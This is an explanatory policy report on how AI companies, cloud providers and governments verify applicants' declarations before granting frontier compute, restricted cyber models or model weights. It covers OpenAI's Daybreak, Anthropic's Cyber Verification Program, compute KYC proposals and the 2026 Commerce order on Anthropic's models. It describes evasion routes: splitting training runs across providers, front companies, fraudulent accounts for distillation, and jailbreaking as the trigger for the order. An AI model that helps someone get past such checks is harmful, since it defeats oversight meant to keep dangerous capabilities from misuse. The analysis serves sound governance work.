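# Verifying what developers declare about safety and use before granting frontier compute or model access

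## What applicants declare and who decides

Frontier AI models are general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced current models. Their developers, and the firms and states that control the hardware they depend on, give some customers more access than others. An organisation that wants more than the ordinary product, such as a large allocation of computing time or a version of a model that refuses fewer requests, usually has to apply. The application usually includes a signed statement of who the applicant is, what it will do with the access and how it will keep the work safe. The recipient then has to decide how far to trust the application.

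The grantor decides whether to give access, and may be a government agency, a public institution that shares out computing time, a cloud provider or an AI company. The applicant is the person or organisation asking for access. A self-attestation is the applicant's signed statement that certain facts are true or that it will follow certain rules. Grantors tend to start with a self-attestation because applicants know their own ownership, plans and security better than any outsider does. That same gap in knowledge makes it weak evidence, because a dishonest applicant can sign the same statement as an honest one and the grantor may not know enough to tell them apart. The grantor can err by giving access to an applicant who should not have it (false acceptance) or by denying it to one who should (false refusal).

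### Four kinds of access

An applicant may want advanced chips, time on someone else's chips, the use of a model that its developer runs, or a copy of the model itself. Compute is the processing power that AI chips supply for training and running models. Its unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. Developers measure a training run by its total FLOP and a chip by how many FLOP it performs per second.

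Governments use export licences to decide whether advanced chips may cross a border, and manufacturers and dealers decide whom to sell to. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by a panel of independent scientists, gives three reasons why chips suit this sort of control: frontier training needs enormous amounts of compute (the amount has roughly doubled every six months for a decade), large clusters are easier to detect than data or algorithms, and a seller can count chips and withhold them. One company, TSMC, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced chips.

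Cloud computing time is the use of chips in someone else's data centre. Commercial cloud providers sell it, and public allocators award it on state-funded machines. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that a developer can rent capacity in another jurisdiction and so avoid hardware controls that depend on where chips are or where a dealer shipped them.

The Board describes a proposal under which a developer would notify its host government, or a designated international body, before training a highly capable model, and the cloud provider would verify that notification before giving the developer compute. At first the rule would cover only large training runs, to spare smaller organisations the burden. The Board considers the scheme technically feasible and leaves the political obstacles aside. The check could still be weak if the provider only has to confirm that a notification was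 filed, which is much easier than confirming that it is accurate.

A hosted model runs on servers that its developer or a cloud partner controls, and customers send it requests over the internet. The AI company normally grants access, even when the applicant is a public body. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* names some of the public bodies that the company has given access to its cybersecurity models: NATO's Communications and Information Agency, the EU cyber agency ENISA, and national cyber agencies in France, Germany and Poland. Sometimes an applicant has to satisfy two companies. A customer can reach OpenAI's restricted cyber models through Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models, but still needs OpenAI's approval.

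Model weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's filters and without the developer seeing how it is used. The developer usually decides who receives the weights. This form of access is the hardest to take back because weights are a file that is easy to copy. A cloud provider can close an account and an AI company can block a user, but a developer that has handed over weights has few ways to learn how many copies exist, so it has to do nearly all of its checking beforehand.

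### Claims and checks

Applicants make much the same claims for all four kinds of access. An eligibility claim describes who the applicant is, who owns or controls it, and whether it belongs to a permitted group. A use plan describes what the applicant will do with the access and for whom. A safety plan describes the tests, safeguards and security controls that the applicant has or will have. Grantors do not always use these names, but the division is recognisable in their rules. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) allow the company to exempt particular partners from some of its prohibitions, and in doing so it reviews the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply.

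Some of the claims are already true or false when the applicant makes them, while others depend on later events. Whether a sanctioned person owns the company is a fact on the day its officer signs the form. A use plan mostly concerns the future, so a plan that was sincere in March can be wrong by June without anyone having lied. Safety plans tend to cover the past, present and future, by describing a test the developer ran last year, a control it operates now, and another it promises to build.

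Attestation, review, verification, monitoring and enforcement are easy to confuse. Suppose a security firm says it will use a model only for penetration testing, which means attacking a client's network with the client's permission to find its weaknesses. The firm attests when its officer signs a statement saying so. The grantor reviews the statement when it reads it and checks whether it is complete, consistent and within the rules. If the grantor decides only on papers that the firm supplied, it has carried out a document review. The grantor verifies the statement when it looks for corroboration, meaning evidence that does not depend on the firm's word, such as confirmation from a client whom the grantor found and contacted itself. After access begins, the grantor monitors what the firm does with the model. Enforcement means acting on a breach, for instance by ending the access.

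The field uses the word "attest" inconsistently. The UN Scientific Advisory Board defines verification as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another, so the checker attests, whereas on application forms the applicant does. The Board still distinguishes self-reporting from verification. It notes that legislation and initiatives in the EU, the US and China include self-reporting by developers, and adds that self-reporting "does not replace the need for external oversight and verification".

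Grantors can also swap one activity for another, as OpenAI did when it replaced prior approval with monitoring. In March 2022 it organised its rules for developers around an "App Review". By late October developers no longer had to wait for approval after submitting an application, and on 9 November 2022 OpenAI dropped registration and said it would use automated and manual monitoring to find violations. Prior approval has since returned for more sensitive cases. The OpenAI policies in force from 20 November 2026 require it for national security, law enforcement and intelligence uses, and for platforms that pass direct access to OpenAI's models on to third parties.

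### One application, from form to decision

Cybersecurity is another such case. OpenAI's ordinary models refuse some requests that could help someone break into a computer, but defenders need some of the same help. For example, a tester may have to write code that exploits a flaw to find out whether it is dangerous. OpenAI therefore runs a trusted access programme, which gives approved users capabilities that the company blocks for others. It launched the programme as Trusted Access for Cyber and now calls it Daybreak.

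As of August 2026, OpenAI's enterprise form had four headings: the organisation's identity, the contact person submitting the form, the organisation's relationship with OpenAI, and how the organisation intends to use the programme. Applicants had to complete the whole form accurately and be willing to answer further questions before and after receiving access.

Most of these headings concern eligibility, one concerns the use plan, and none covers the applicant's own safeguards. That omission is understandable, because the models stay on servers where OpenAI's restrictions continue to apply. OpenAI also makes some security measures conditions of access instead of asking applicants to describe their own. Organisations in the programme's higher tier must enforce single sign-on, so that employees log in through one centrally managed account. For GPT-6 Cyber, the programme's most tightly restricted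 model, OpenAI by default also accepts programmatic requests only from network addresses on an approved list. A developer asking for compute to train its own frontier model would have far more to declare about safety, and the grantor could not supply the safeguards for it in this way.

The form came with an addendum to the customer's contract, in which the customer "represents and warrants" that its answers are "true and correct in all respects". A customer would ordinarily breach this contractual guarantee if an answer was wrong, even if everybody at the company believed it. The person who signs declares that the answers are correct and complete to the best of their knowledge and belief, after due inquiry and reasonable care. If they asked the right questions and a colleague gave them a false answer, their own declaration is still true, although the company is in breach. The signatory also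 confirms that they have the authority to sign and have obtained the necessary internal approvals.

This arrangement puts the risk of error on the organisation, which gives it a reason to check its answers before sending them. It does not help OpenAI identify which answers are wrong, and a warranty does little to deter an applicant that intends to deceive or a shell company with nothing to lose.

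Under the addendum, the customer must report material changes to its answers for as long as it uses the programme, and the signatory promises to notify OpenAI promptly in writing on discovering that any answer is not, or is no longer, correct and complete. The customer's duty covers "material changes", but under the next sentence failure to report a change in any of the information is a material breach, so a careful customer would report every change. Under either reading, OpenAI depends on the customer to notice and report changes. A new owner who bought the company to gain access to the model would be unlikely to report the change of ownership.

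The addendum also turns the use plan into a limit on use. Only the customer's own personnel may use the access, and only for legitimate, defensive and authorised security work. The customer may not share or sell access to third parties without OpenAI's written consent.

By November 2026 OpenAI had moved enterprise applications inside its products. OpenAI says any user can start one, but an administrator of the organisation must approve and submit it. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, Persona, an identity-verification company, then emails the contact named on the form and asks them to complete a "Know Your Business" check, the corporate version of the know-your-customer (KYC) checks that banks use to establish a customer's identity, ownership and risk. OpenAI then checks eligibility and suitability internally. Individuals who apply on their own account face a separate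 identity check.

OpenAI says little about how those internal checks work, but it names factors it weighs: identity and trust verification, risk, the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. The last factor concerns the applicant's merit more than the truth of what it declares, so OpenAI may turn down an applicant that is honest about its identity and its plans. OpenAI also states that a contract or purchase does not guarantee access.

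OpenAI approves organisations separately for each level of cyber access. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on some general models for work such as malware analysis and checking patches. Daybreak Red covers penetration testing and exploit development, and gives access to specialised cyber models. GPT-6 Cyber needs a further approval on top of Red. Separate approvals let OpenAI ask for stronger evidence where a mistake would do more harm, and OpenAI says that Red requires "stronger verification".

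Even then, the new access is off by default. The customer's administrators choose which employees or projects receive it, and employees who use Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, with a ChatGPT login must also switch it on. OpenAI therefore decides which organisation to trust but leaves the choice of people to that organisation. An administrator could give access to someone who misuses it even if the original application was entirely accurate.

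OpenAI writes on its current form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that its requests for identification and professional use-case information "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse", but that it expects them to reduce the risk meaningfully when combined with its other cyber safeguards. The August form included the same caveat.

### Whether the August terms still apply

The change of name leaves some doubt about whether the addendum still applies. OpenAI describes Daybreak Access as its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, and the requirements for joining are the same as in August. A new name would not ordinarily cancel an addendum that a customer had already accepted as part of its contract. It is less certain whether the addendum applies to new applicants. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, have no section on Daybreak or Trusted Access, and the help pages point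 users to OpenAI's terms, its usage policies and a Cyber Abuse Policy without mentioning the addendum.

OpenAI has changed at least one part of the wording, its definition of cyber abuse. In August 2026, it defined the term mainly by listing activities such as credential theft, data exfiltration and denial-of-service attacks. The later definition is broader and depends on authorisation. It covers compromising the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information system, including "dual-use" activity that has a malicious purpose or lacks or exceeds permission. New applicants probably still guarantee their answers in some form, since accurate completion is still required, but the exact warranty can safely be cited only as the August 2026 term.

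The answer matters more for what OpenAI can do about a false statement than for whether it can detect one. A criminal posing as a penetration tester can complete the same form as a real tester and accept the same terms, old or new. The grantor can tell them apart only by checking something the impostor cannot easily produce, such as confirmation from a client that it hired the firm. Likewise, verifying a claim about ownership, a research plan or a developer's safeguards requires evidence that would look different if the claim were false.

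## Eligibility: checking who the applicant is

Grantors have to check an applicant's identity, ownership and control, and status separately, because an applicant can tell the truth about one and lie about another. Status means belonging to a group that matters under the rules, such as members of a profession, nationals of a country, or people and firms under sanctions. A person with a genuine passport may invent a job, and a properly registered company may belong to someone the grantor would refuse.

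| Claim | Usual check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's identity | Photo identification and a live selfie | The person at the camera resembles the holder of an apparently genuine document | What the person wants, and whether they act for someone else |
| A company's identity | Incorporation papers, tax number, registry entry | The company legally exists | Whether it does any real business |
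| Ownership and control | Comparison of declared owners and directors with registries | The declaration matches the record | Private agreements and owners who use stand-ins |
| Profession | Confirmation from an employer or professional body | The person holds the job or qualification | Whether the request has anything to do with the job |
| Nationality | Passport or residence permit | The person holds that citizenship or right of residence | Other nationalities, and who else uses the account |
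| Sanctions | Comparison of names with government lists | No match on the day of the check | Aliases, unlisted affiliates and later additions |

Different people may own and control a company. Someone with a tenth of the shares may be able to appoint the board, and a majority shareholder may have signed that power away. Registries are also weaker evidence than they seem, because many of them mainly record what companies file. If a grantor finds the same owner on the application form and in the registry, both entries may come from the company itself, so the match may not be independent confirmation.

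### Checks on individuals

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, asks for identification when users want certain capabilities and sometimes as part of routine checks. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users need a physical government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic does not accept scans, digital IDs, student cards or employee badges. Persona, which also checks OpenAI's business applicants, carries out the verification. The process confirms a security researcher's identity but not that they work in security.

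OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to have a paid plan, the Advanced Account Security setting turned on and at least one hardware security key before they start identity verification. The key must meet FIDO2, an open standard for logging in without a password. Existing users had until 1 October 2026 to comply.

When the user registers a hardware key, the device creates two linked cryptographic keys, gives the public one to OpenAI and keeps the private one. At each login, OpenAI sends a new challenge, the device signs it with the private key, and OpenAI checks the signature with the public key. OpenAI accepts only devices whose private key cannot be copied or backed up. It also checks signed information from the device that identifies its hardware model. This check, called attestation, does not establish whether the applicant is honest.

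A thief with a stolen password cannot answer the challenge, and an approved user cannot share access by emailing a password to friends. The user can still lend the device to someone or sell it along with the account, because OpenAI learns at login only that somebody has the registered key. It needs the identity check to connect that key to a named person, which may be why users who lose access over their security settings have to verify their identity again.

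Identity checks can go wrong. OpenAI removed access from some individual Daybreak Blue accounts after correcting what it described as a technical issue in its verification process. It told the affected users to reapply and called the problem its own error, but did not say whether the issue had let in people who should have failed the check.

An AI company can also ask an applicant to log in to an existing account with a cloud provider and authorise a link to it, which is good evidence that the applicant controls the account. A long-standing account with a payment history is harder to fabricate than a new email address. But the link is poor evidence that the applicant is honest, because an intruder with stolen credentials can complete it, as can a legitimate holder who plans to misuse the model.

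Dishonest applicants can also spread their activity across many accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, and it requires many of them. Requiring a document, a live face and a hardware key for each account would make such an operation slower and more expensive, although a well-funded organisation could pay real people to pass the checks.

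### Know-your-customer checks for compute

A cloud provider selling a large block of computing time usually deals with a company, so it has to check more than the identity of the person who signs. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require such checks. They modelled their scheme on the rules for banks.

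1. The government sets a threshold in total FLOP, initially around the amount that developers used for the leading models of 2023, and reviews it regularly.
2. The provider works out each customer's total from the type of chip and the hours billed. It needs no access to the customer's code or data.
3. Before a customer crosses the threshold, the provider collects its incorporation papers, tax number and registered address, along with the names of its directors and senior managers.
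4. The provider identifies the beneficial owners, meaning individuals who exercise substantial control or own at least 25%. It records their dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government ID numbers.
5. The provider compares these details with domestic and foreign government registries. It also asks for a general account of what the compute is for and, where relevant, who will sublet it.
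6. The provider compares the customer with a high-risk profile that the government has defined, and reports any match. It refuses access where other rules require it, and keeps records of its decisions.

Suppose the government sets the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and a customer rents 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second at full speed. Together the chips perform 10¹⁹ operations per second and reach the threshold after 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80%, which would come on about days 58 and 93. If the customer reached the threshold without completing the checks, the provider would end the customer's access.

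In practice, Egan and Heim expect providers to know much earlier, because customers who need thousands of connected chips generally have to negotiate with a sales team and reserve the chips in advance. They also expect most customers to use either far less than the threshold or far more, so few would cross it unnoticed.

The high-risk profile could include a match with the Treasury's sanctions list or the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive certain US goods. It could also include unclear funding, internet addresses in a country of concern, or a request for much more compute than developers of the leading models normally use. Some of these signs don't depend on the applicant's word, so they are better evidence than another signed form.

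A high threshold keeps compliance costs down. US financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022, and Egan and Heim wanted to avoid anything similar for ordinary cloud customers. When they wrote, their threshold would have covered only a handful of models. But it misses anyone who can do harm with less compute. Egan and Heim acknowledge that smaller, specialised models already raised concerns about biological and chemical weapons, and they leave those risks to other safeguards. They also exclude the compute that customers use to run finished models.

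Developers could also evade the scheme. When US banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers split their transactions into smaller ones, a practice called structuring. In the example above, a developer that divided its work equally among five providers would use 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at each, only 20% of the threshold, and trigger no warning. Splitting a training run has technical drawbacks, because developers prefer one large, closely connected cluster. Providers could look for split runs by comparing customer lists, but US competition law may restrict what they share. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists.

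### What US law requires of cloud providers

Egan and Heim noted in 2023 that US cloud providers had no obligation to verify customers' identities before granting access to advanced AI compute. President Trump had ordered the Commerce Department in January 2021 to make cloud providers identify their customers, so that foreign hackers could not hide behind rented servers. Commerce published its proposed rule three years later, on 29 January 2024.

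The proposal would have required US cloud infrastructure providers to run a written customer identification programme. They would have had to find out whether customers and their beneficial owners were foreign, verify the identity of those who were, and make sure their foreign resellers did the same. They would also have had to report to Commerce when a foreign customer's transaction could result in training a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity.

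Commerce would have had providers verify foreign customers with accounts of any size, whereas Egan and Heim would have them verify very large customers of any nationality. A US developer training a frontier model would therefore have faced the full checks only under Egan and Heim's scheme, and a foreign student renting one server would have faced them only under Commerce's.

Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule, and a proposed rule is not binding. The reporting duty for AI training also lost part of its basis in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that had called for it. The United States therefore seems to have no general KYC duty for compute, although Commerce requires customer checks for some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips. Providers may still check customers for commercial reasons or to comply with sanctions.

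A related gap is that foreign customers can rent chips they could not lawfully import. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. In them, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code.

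Members of Congress have tried to change this. A House bill of July 2023 would have prohibited support for remote use of controlled chips by actors in China or Macau. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban because a provider can measure and switch off cloud access, whereas a government cannot recall an exported chip. The more flexible Remote Access Security Act would authorise BIS to regulate remote access to controlled items. It was still pending on 30 June 2026, according to Mayer Brown.

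### The order that Anthropic could not apply

By then Commerce had acted as though it had power over remote access to models. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a model for general use. It gave a much smaller group Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign person access to it. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes his instruction as covering "any destination worldwide" and any foreign person "wherever located". It also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

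Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick acted after Amazon raised concerns about jailbreaking, or getting around a model's safeguards. The administration said that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic replied that it had reviewed a demonstration of the technique, which found a few minor and previously known vulnerabilities. It said other public models could also find them without any bypass.

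Anthropic now had to identify which of its users were foreign persons, a status it had not needed to record before. It received the letter at 5:21 p.m. and disabled both models for every customer, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. According to Mayer Brown, the company said that blocking only foreign persons on short notice was not technically feasible.

Part of the difficulty was scale, as Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The legal definition of a "foreign person" added to the difficulty. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that under the export regulations the term broadly covers anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, plus any entity incorporated outside the United States. A passport check alone would misclassify people because it could not distinguish a French citizen with permanent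 residence in Ohio, who falls outside the definition, from a French colleague on a short visit, who falls within it.

Blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough either, because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic could have asked users to tick a box declaring that they were US persons, but those declarations would have been unverified, and the company would probably have been responsible for false ones.

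Business customers posed a further problem. Many reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that customers had embedded models in internal tools and autonomous agents, so foreign employees or contractors could use them indirectly. Anthropic can recognise the customer's credential when a request arrives, but to learn the nationality of the person behind it, it would have needed customers to screen their own staff and, if they resold the service, their clients' staff.

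On 26 June Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). The dispute ended when the government withdrew the nationality rule, and the episode produced no public evidence that a developer could apply such a rule across a mass-market model.

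Blocking everyone eliminated false acceptance, but it also refused every American user whom the order had left eligible. A grantor that already held reliable evidence of its users' status might have avoided many of these refusals, but it would have had to collect immigration and nationality records from a very large number of people who posed no particular risk.

### Whether access counts as an export

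Developers will need such records if the government can lawfully treat a conversation with a model as an export. Lutnick relied on an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a single company confidentially that it needs a licence. He also relied on the idea of a deemed export, under which releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as sending it to that person's home country.

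Harvard Law Review argues that this theory fits hosted models poorly. The user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never sees the weights, architecture or source code. BIS said in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. The deemed export regulations also exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it.

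Commerce's best reply may be that access starts to resemble a transfer of the technology itself if a rival can copy much of a model's ability by collecting its answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review responds by pointing to the object-code exclusion, which applies even though laborious extraction is possible there too. That response seems persuasive on the text of the regulations, but it does less to resolve the underlying security concern.

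Mayer Brown separately objects to the scope of the licence requirement. Lutnick cited a regulation on military-intelligence users and uses in particular countries, including China and Russia, but he imposed the requirement on foreign persons everywhere. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) also questioned whether Commerce had followed the required interagency and public notice process. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler later told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law required none (S&P Global, 2026). Commerce withdrew the controls without resolving the legal question, so another developer could face the same demand.

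### The trusted-partner list

Lutnick's letter of 26 June allowed Anthropic to serve a customer, including its foreign employees, after confirming that the customer appeared in Annex A, the government's list. This replaced a requirement to establish the nationality of each person using Mythos 5, which Anthropic could not do. Much of the checking moved from Anthropic to the government, which had to decide whom to list, and to the listed organisations, which had to control who used their accounts.

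Little is public about how the government chose them. Mayer Brown quotes a statement in which Anthropic described the approved group as US organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure". An unnamed source in GDN Online's *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 cleared for limited critical infrastructure use* said that many belonged to Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic had already given selected partners access to Mythos. This suggests that the government drew partly on Anthropic's earlier choices. Lutnick wrote that Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks", the danger that a model reaches someone who should not have it, but he gave no test that an organisation outside the list could try to meet. He also reserved the right to change the list at any time.

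Annex A applied only to Mythos 5, but the government was using trusted partners more widely. On 2 June the president had signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before releasing them to "other trusted partners". The order was voluntary and created no licensing system (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). Later that month the administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). OpenAI started with a small group and shared the participants' names with the government.

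Accounts differ on who made the decisions after that. Two unnamed people told CNBC in July that the administration was now dictating which companies could use the latest models, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), republished by ChinaTechNews.com. A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases. Both statements could be accurate if officials influence the list of early users without formally approving the release. TNW's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* takes the stronger view that Gold Eagle, the government's new clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities, had turned a voluntary request into something close to a mandatory checkpoint.

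Applicants had little information about the criteria they had to meet. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes membership of the trusted-partner programme as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". In August the White House finalised its voluntary framework for testing models, but it had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, criticises the classified threshold in the June order and the lack of visible criteria.

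Trusted partner status therefore shows only that the government was willing to let an organisation have access, and perhaps that the organisation runs important infrastructure. Without the criteria, another grantor cannot tell whether officials examined the organisation's owners, staff or security, and would be unwise to rely on the label instead of doing its own checks.

### Hidden intent, front companies and restricted parents

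Suppose a penetration tester who intends to break into a former employer's network applies for access to restricted cyber capabilities under her own name. Her passport is genuine, her face matches it, and her current employer confirms her job. She registers a hardware key and doesn't share it. She still passes every eligibility check, because what she claimed about her eligibility is true.

If an applicant misuses the model, identity checks still let the grantor block her and recognise her if she applies again. Being identifiable may deter someone with a career to protect, but it will do much less to deter someone the courts cannot reach. To stop an applicant before she misuses the model, the grantor would have to learn something about her plans.

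A front company hides who the applicant is really acting for. A laboratory under US restrictions could pay a lawyer to form a company in a permitted country, with a local director who holds all the shares and has privately agreed to follow the laboratory's instructions. The incorporation papers and tax number would be valid, the registry would name the director as sole owner, and he would be on no sanctions list. A provider that ran only the document checks in Egan and Heim's scheme would find that everything matched.

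The provider has a better chance of detecting deception if it checks where the applicant's money comes from and how the applicant uses its access. It can ask how a company with no revenue funded a large cluster, and refuse access until it can confirm the answer. It may also see large amounts of data going to a country of concern. These signs don't prove deception. A new company with foreign investors and engineers overseas could look much the same, so a provider that refused access on these signs alone would turn away some honest applicants. Egan and Heim suggest that a government team could investigate companies itself and carry out spot checks, because so few customers are above the threshold.

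Egan and Heim also hoped that a US duty to report beneficial owners, due to start in January 2024, would make shell companies less useful. In March 2025, the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from that duty. A provider dealing with a US front company can therefore expect less help from the federal ownership register than Egan and Heim anticipated.

A subsidiary with a restricted parent may declare this openly. Suppose a company incorporated in Delaware states that a firm on the Entity List owns all its shares. Under Harvard Law Review's definition, the company is not a foreign person, because it was formed in the United States, but an American bank's subsidiary incorporated in France is. A grantor that checked only place of incorporation would admit the Delaware company and refuse the bank's subsidiary.

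The 25% test for beneficial owners can miss the parent too, because it covers only individuals. If thousands of shareholders own the parent, perhaps none holds 25%. The grantor would then see the names of managers who exercise substantial control, but the restricted firm itself does not have to be listed among the beneficial owners. A search of the sanctions lists under the subsidiary's name might also find nothing. The grantor has to identify every company in the ownership chain and check each one.

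The grantor also needs a rule for how far a restriction extends down a chain of ownership. Suppose a restricted firm owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% of the applicant. Multiplying the shares gives the firm an indirect stake of 36%, so a grantor using this method with a 50% limit would approve the applicant, even though the restricted firm may control the majority vote at each step. For its own sanctions, the Treasury instead checks for majority ownership at each link, so it would treat the applicant as blocked if the restricted firm were blocked.

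Control can also come through loans, contracts or personal ties, which a shareholder list doesn't show. Egan and Heim would therefore have providers consider whether directors have significant links to a country of concern, or whether senior managers are currently affiliated with its research institutions. These checks could reveal hidden influence, but they could also count against an independent company whose chief scientist has kept an honorary post at a university in that country.

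## Use plans: checking what the applicant intends to do

A penetration tester who intends to break into a former employer's network can pass every eligibility check, so a grantor that wants to stop her beforehand has to examine her use plan. A use plan makes claims about purpose, activity, beneficiary and scope. The purpose is the result the applicant wants, such as closing a bank's security holes before criminals find them. The activity is the work, for instance writing code that exploits one of those holes. The beneficiary is whoever receives the result, which may be the applicant, a client or a government. The scope limits which systems the applicant will touch, which staff will do the work, and how much compute they will use and for how long.

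Purpose is the hardest of these to check because people with opposite aims can do the same work. Suppose two people ask a model to write an exploit for the same flaw in the same mail server software. One has to convince a client that a patch is urgent, and the other wants to read a stranger's email. Their requests could be identical, and the same answer would satisfy both. The two people differ in whose server they target and what they do with the code afterwards, but their requests don't have to mention either.

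OpenAI defines cyber abuse by intent and permission, so it can allow an activity for one customer and forbid it for another. Permission is easier to check than intent, since whoever grants access can ask the owner of the server being tested. But permission does not prove intent, because a tester with a valid contract can still sell a copy of what she finds.

The same difficulty arises with compute. A laboratory that trains a model to discard toxic drug candidates could later reverse the model's ranking to search for toxic ones. During training, the allocator would see the same data, code and number of GPU hours whichever use the laboratory intended. (A GPU hour is one graphics processing unit, the chip that does most AI work, running for one hour.)

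### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program relaxes the company's cyber safeguards for verified security professionals. The program had one level of access until October 2026, when Anthropic divided it into three tiers.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who may apply | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, detecting attacks, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
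| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, imitating attackers, developing exploits and offensive tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 | None |

In every tier, Anthropic forbids mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with "stated malicious intent". An attacker can get around the last rule by not stating their intent.

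Every applicant has to describe its security work and how it will use Claude. For Defense Access, that description is the whole of the use plan. The applicant also verifies its identity and accepts the terms, and organisations attest to security controls that become stricter in the higher tiers. For Red Team Access, Anthropic wants further evidence, which depends on the applicant:

- An in-house team supplies proof of its employer's security programme, names the team and its lead, and confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It adds certifications, published work or a redacted test report.
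- An established testing firm needs one credential in its own name, such as an accreditation from CREST, a professional body for security testers, or a recent credit for a vulnerability in the public CVE catalogue.
- A smaller firm without such a credential needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.
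- A government team supplies much the same as an in-house team, without the proof of a security programme.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns what the applicant already does. A firm's CREST accreditation shows that it tests networks professionally, but not whose networks it will test in future. The confirmation about advance approval comes closest to evidence of future use. However, Anthropic does not list the signed approvals themselves, and for testing firms it does not list the confirmation either.

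Applicants for Specialized Access must be more specific. They must show they have authority to test systems such as power grids or interbank transfer networks, and detail the activities they cannot carry out under Red Team Access. Running a power grid is not enough to qualify. Anthropic reviews each of these applications in depth with the US government. While an application for either of the upper tiers is under review, the applicant receives a lower tier if they qualify for one.

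Approval can still cover more than the plan described. In September 2026, under the old single level, Anthropic told an applicant in *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026) that it had adjusted its safeguards "to allow for the cyber use cases you described". It also said that dual-use activities such as basic penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounty work would no longer be blocked by default on the account. An applicant who had described only bug bounty work (reporting flaws to companies that pay for them) would apparently have received the rest as well. The new tiers are narrower, but each still permits a category of work rather than a particular project.

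### Grounds for refusal and work for customers

An earlier version of the programme's help page, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* as it stood in October, named five factors that might keep an organisation out:

1. Its main business falls outside defence.
2. Anthropic cannot confirm who it is or what it does.
3. The legal and regulatory environment in which it operates creates a risk that someone could divert the capabilities or compel it to give access.
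4. It primarily serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, which raises the risk that it passes the capabilities on or that someone repurposes them.
5. It has applied for a tier whose requirements it does not meet.

An applicant's legal environment and customers can count against it even if its plan is sincere. For example, a firm may intend to use the model only for defence but operate under a government that can order it to hand over its account. Describing the firm's purpose better would not reduce that risk.

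Anthropic had removed its list of factors from the page by early December 2026. It may well weigh the same factors, but rejected applicants can no longer use the list to work out which one applied to them. They can reapply after seven days, and Anthropic recommends doing so if something has changed or they have stronger evidence. The page's October version gave a review target of seven business days for all tiers. It also said that members of Project Glasswing would move into Specialized Access without new approval for current models.

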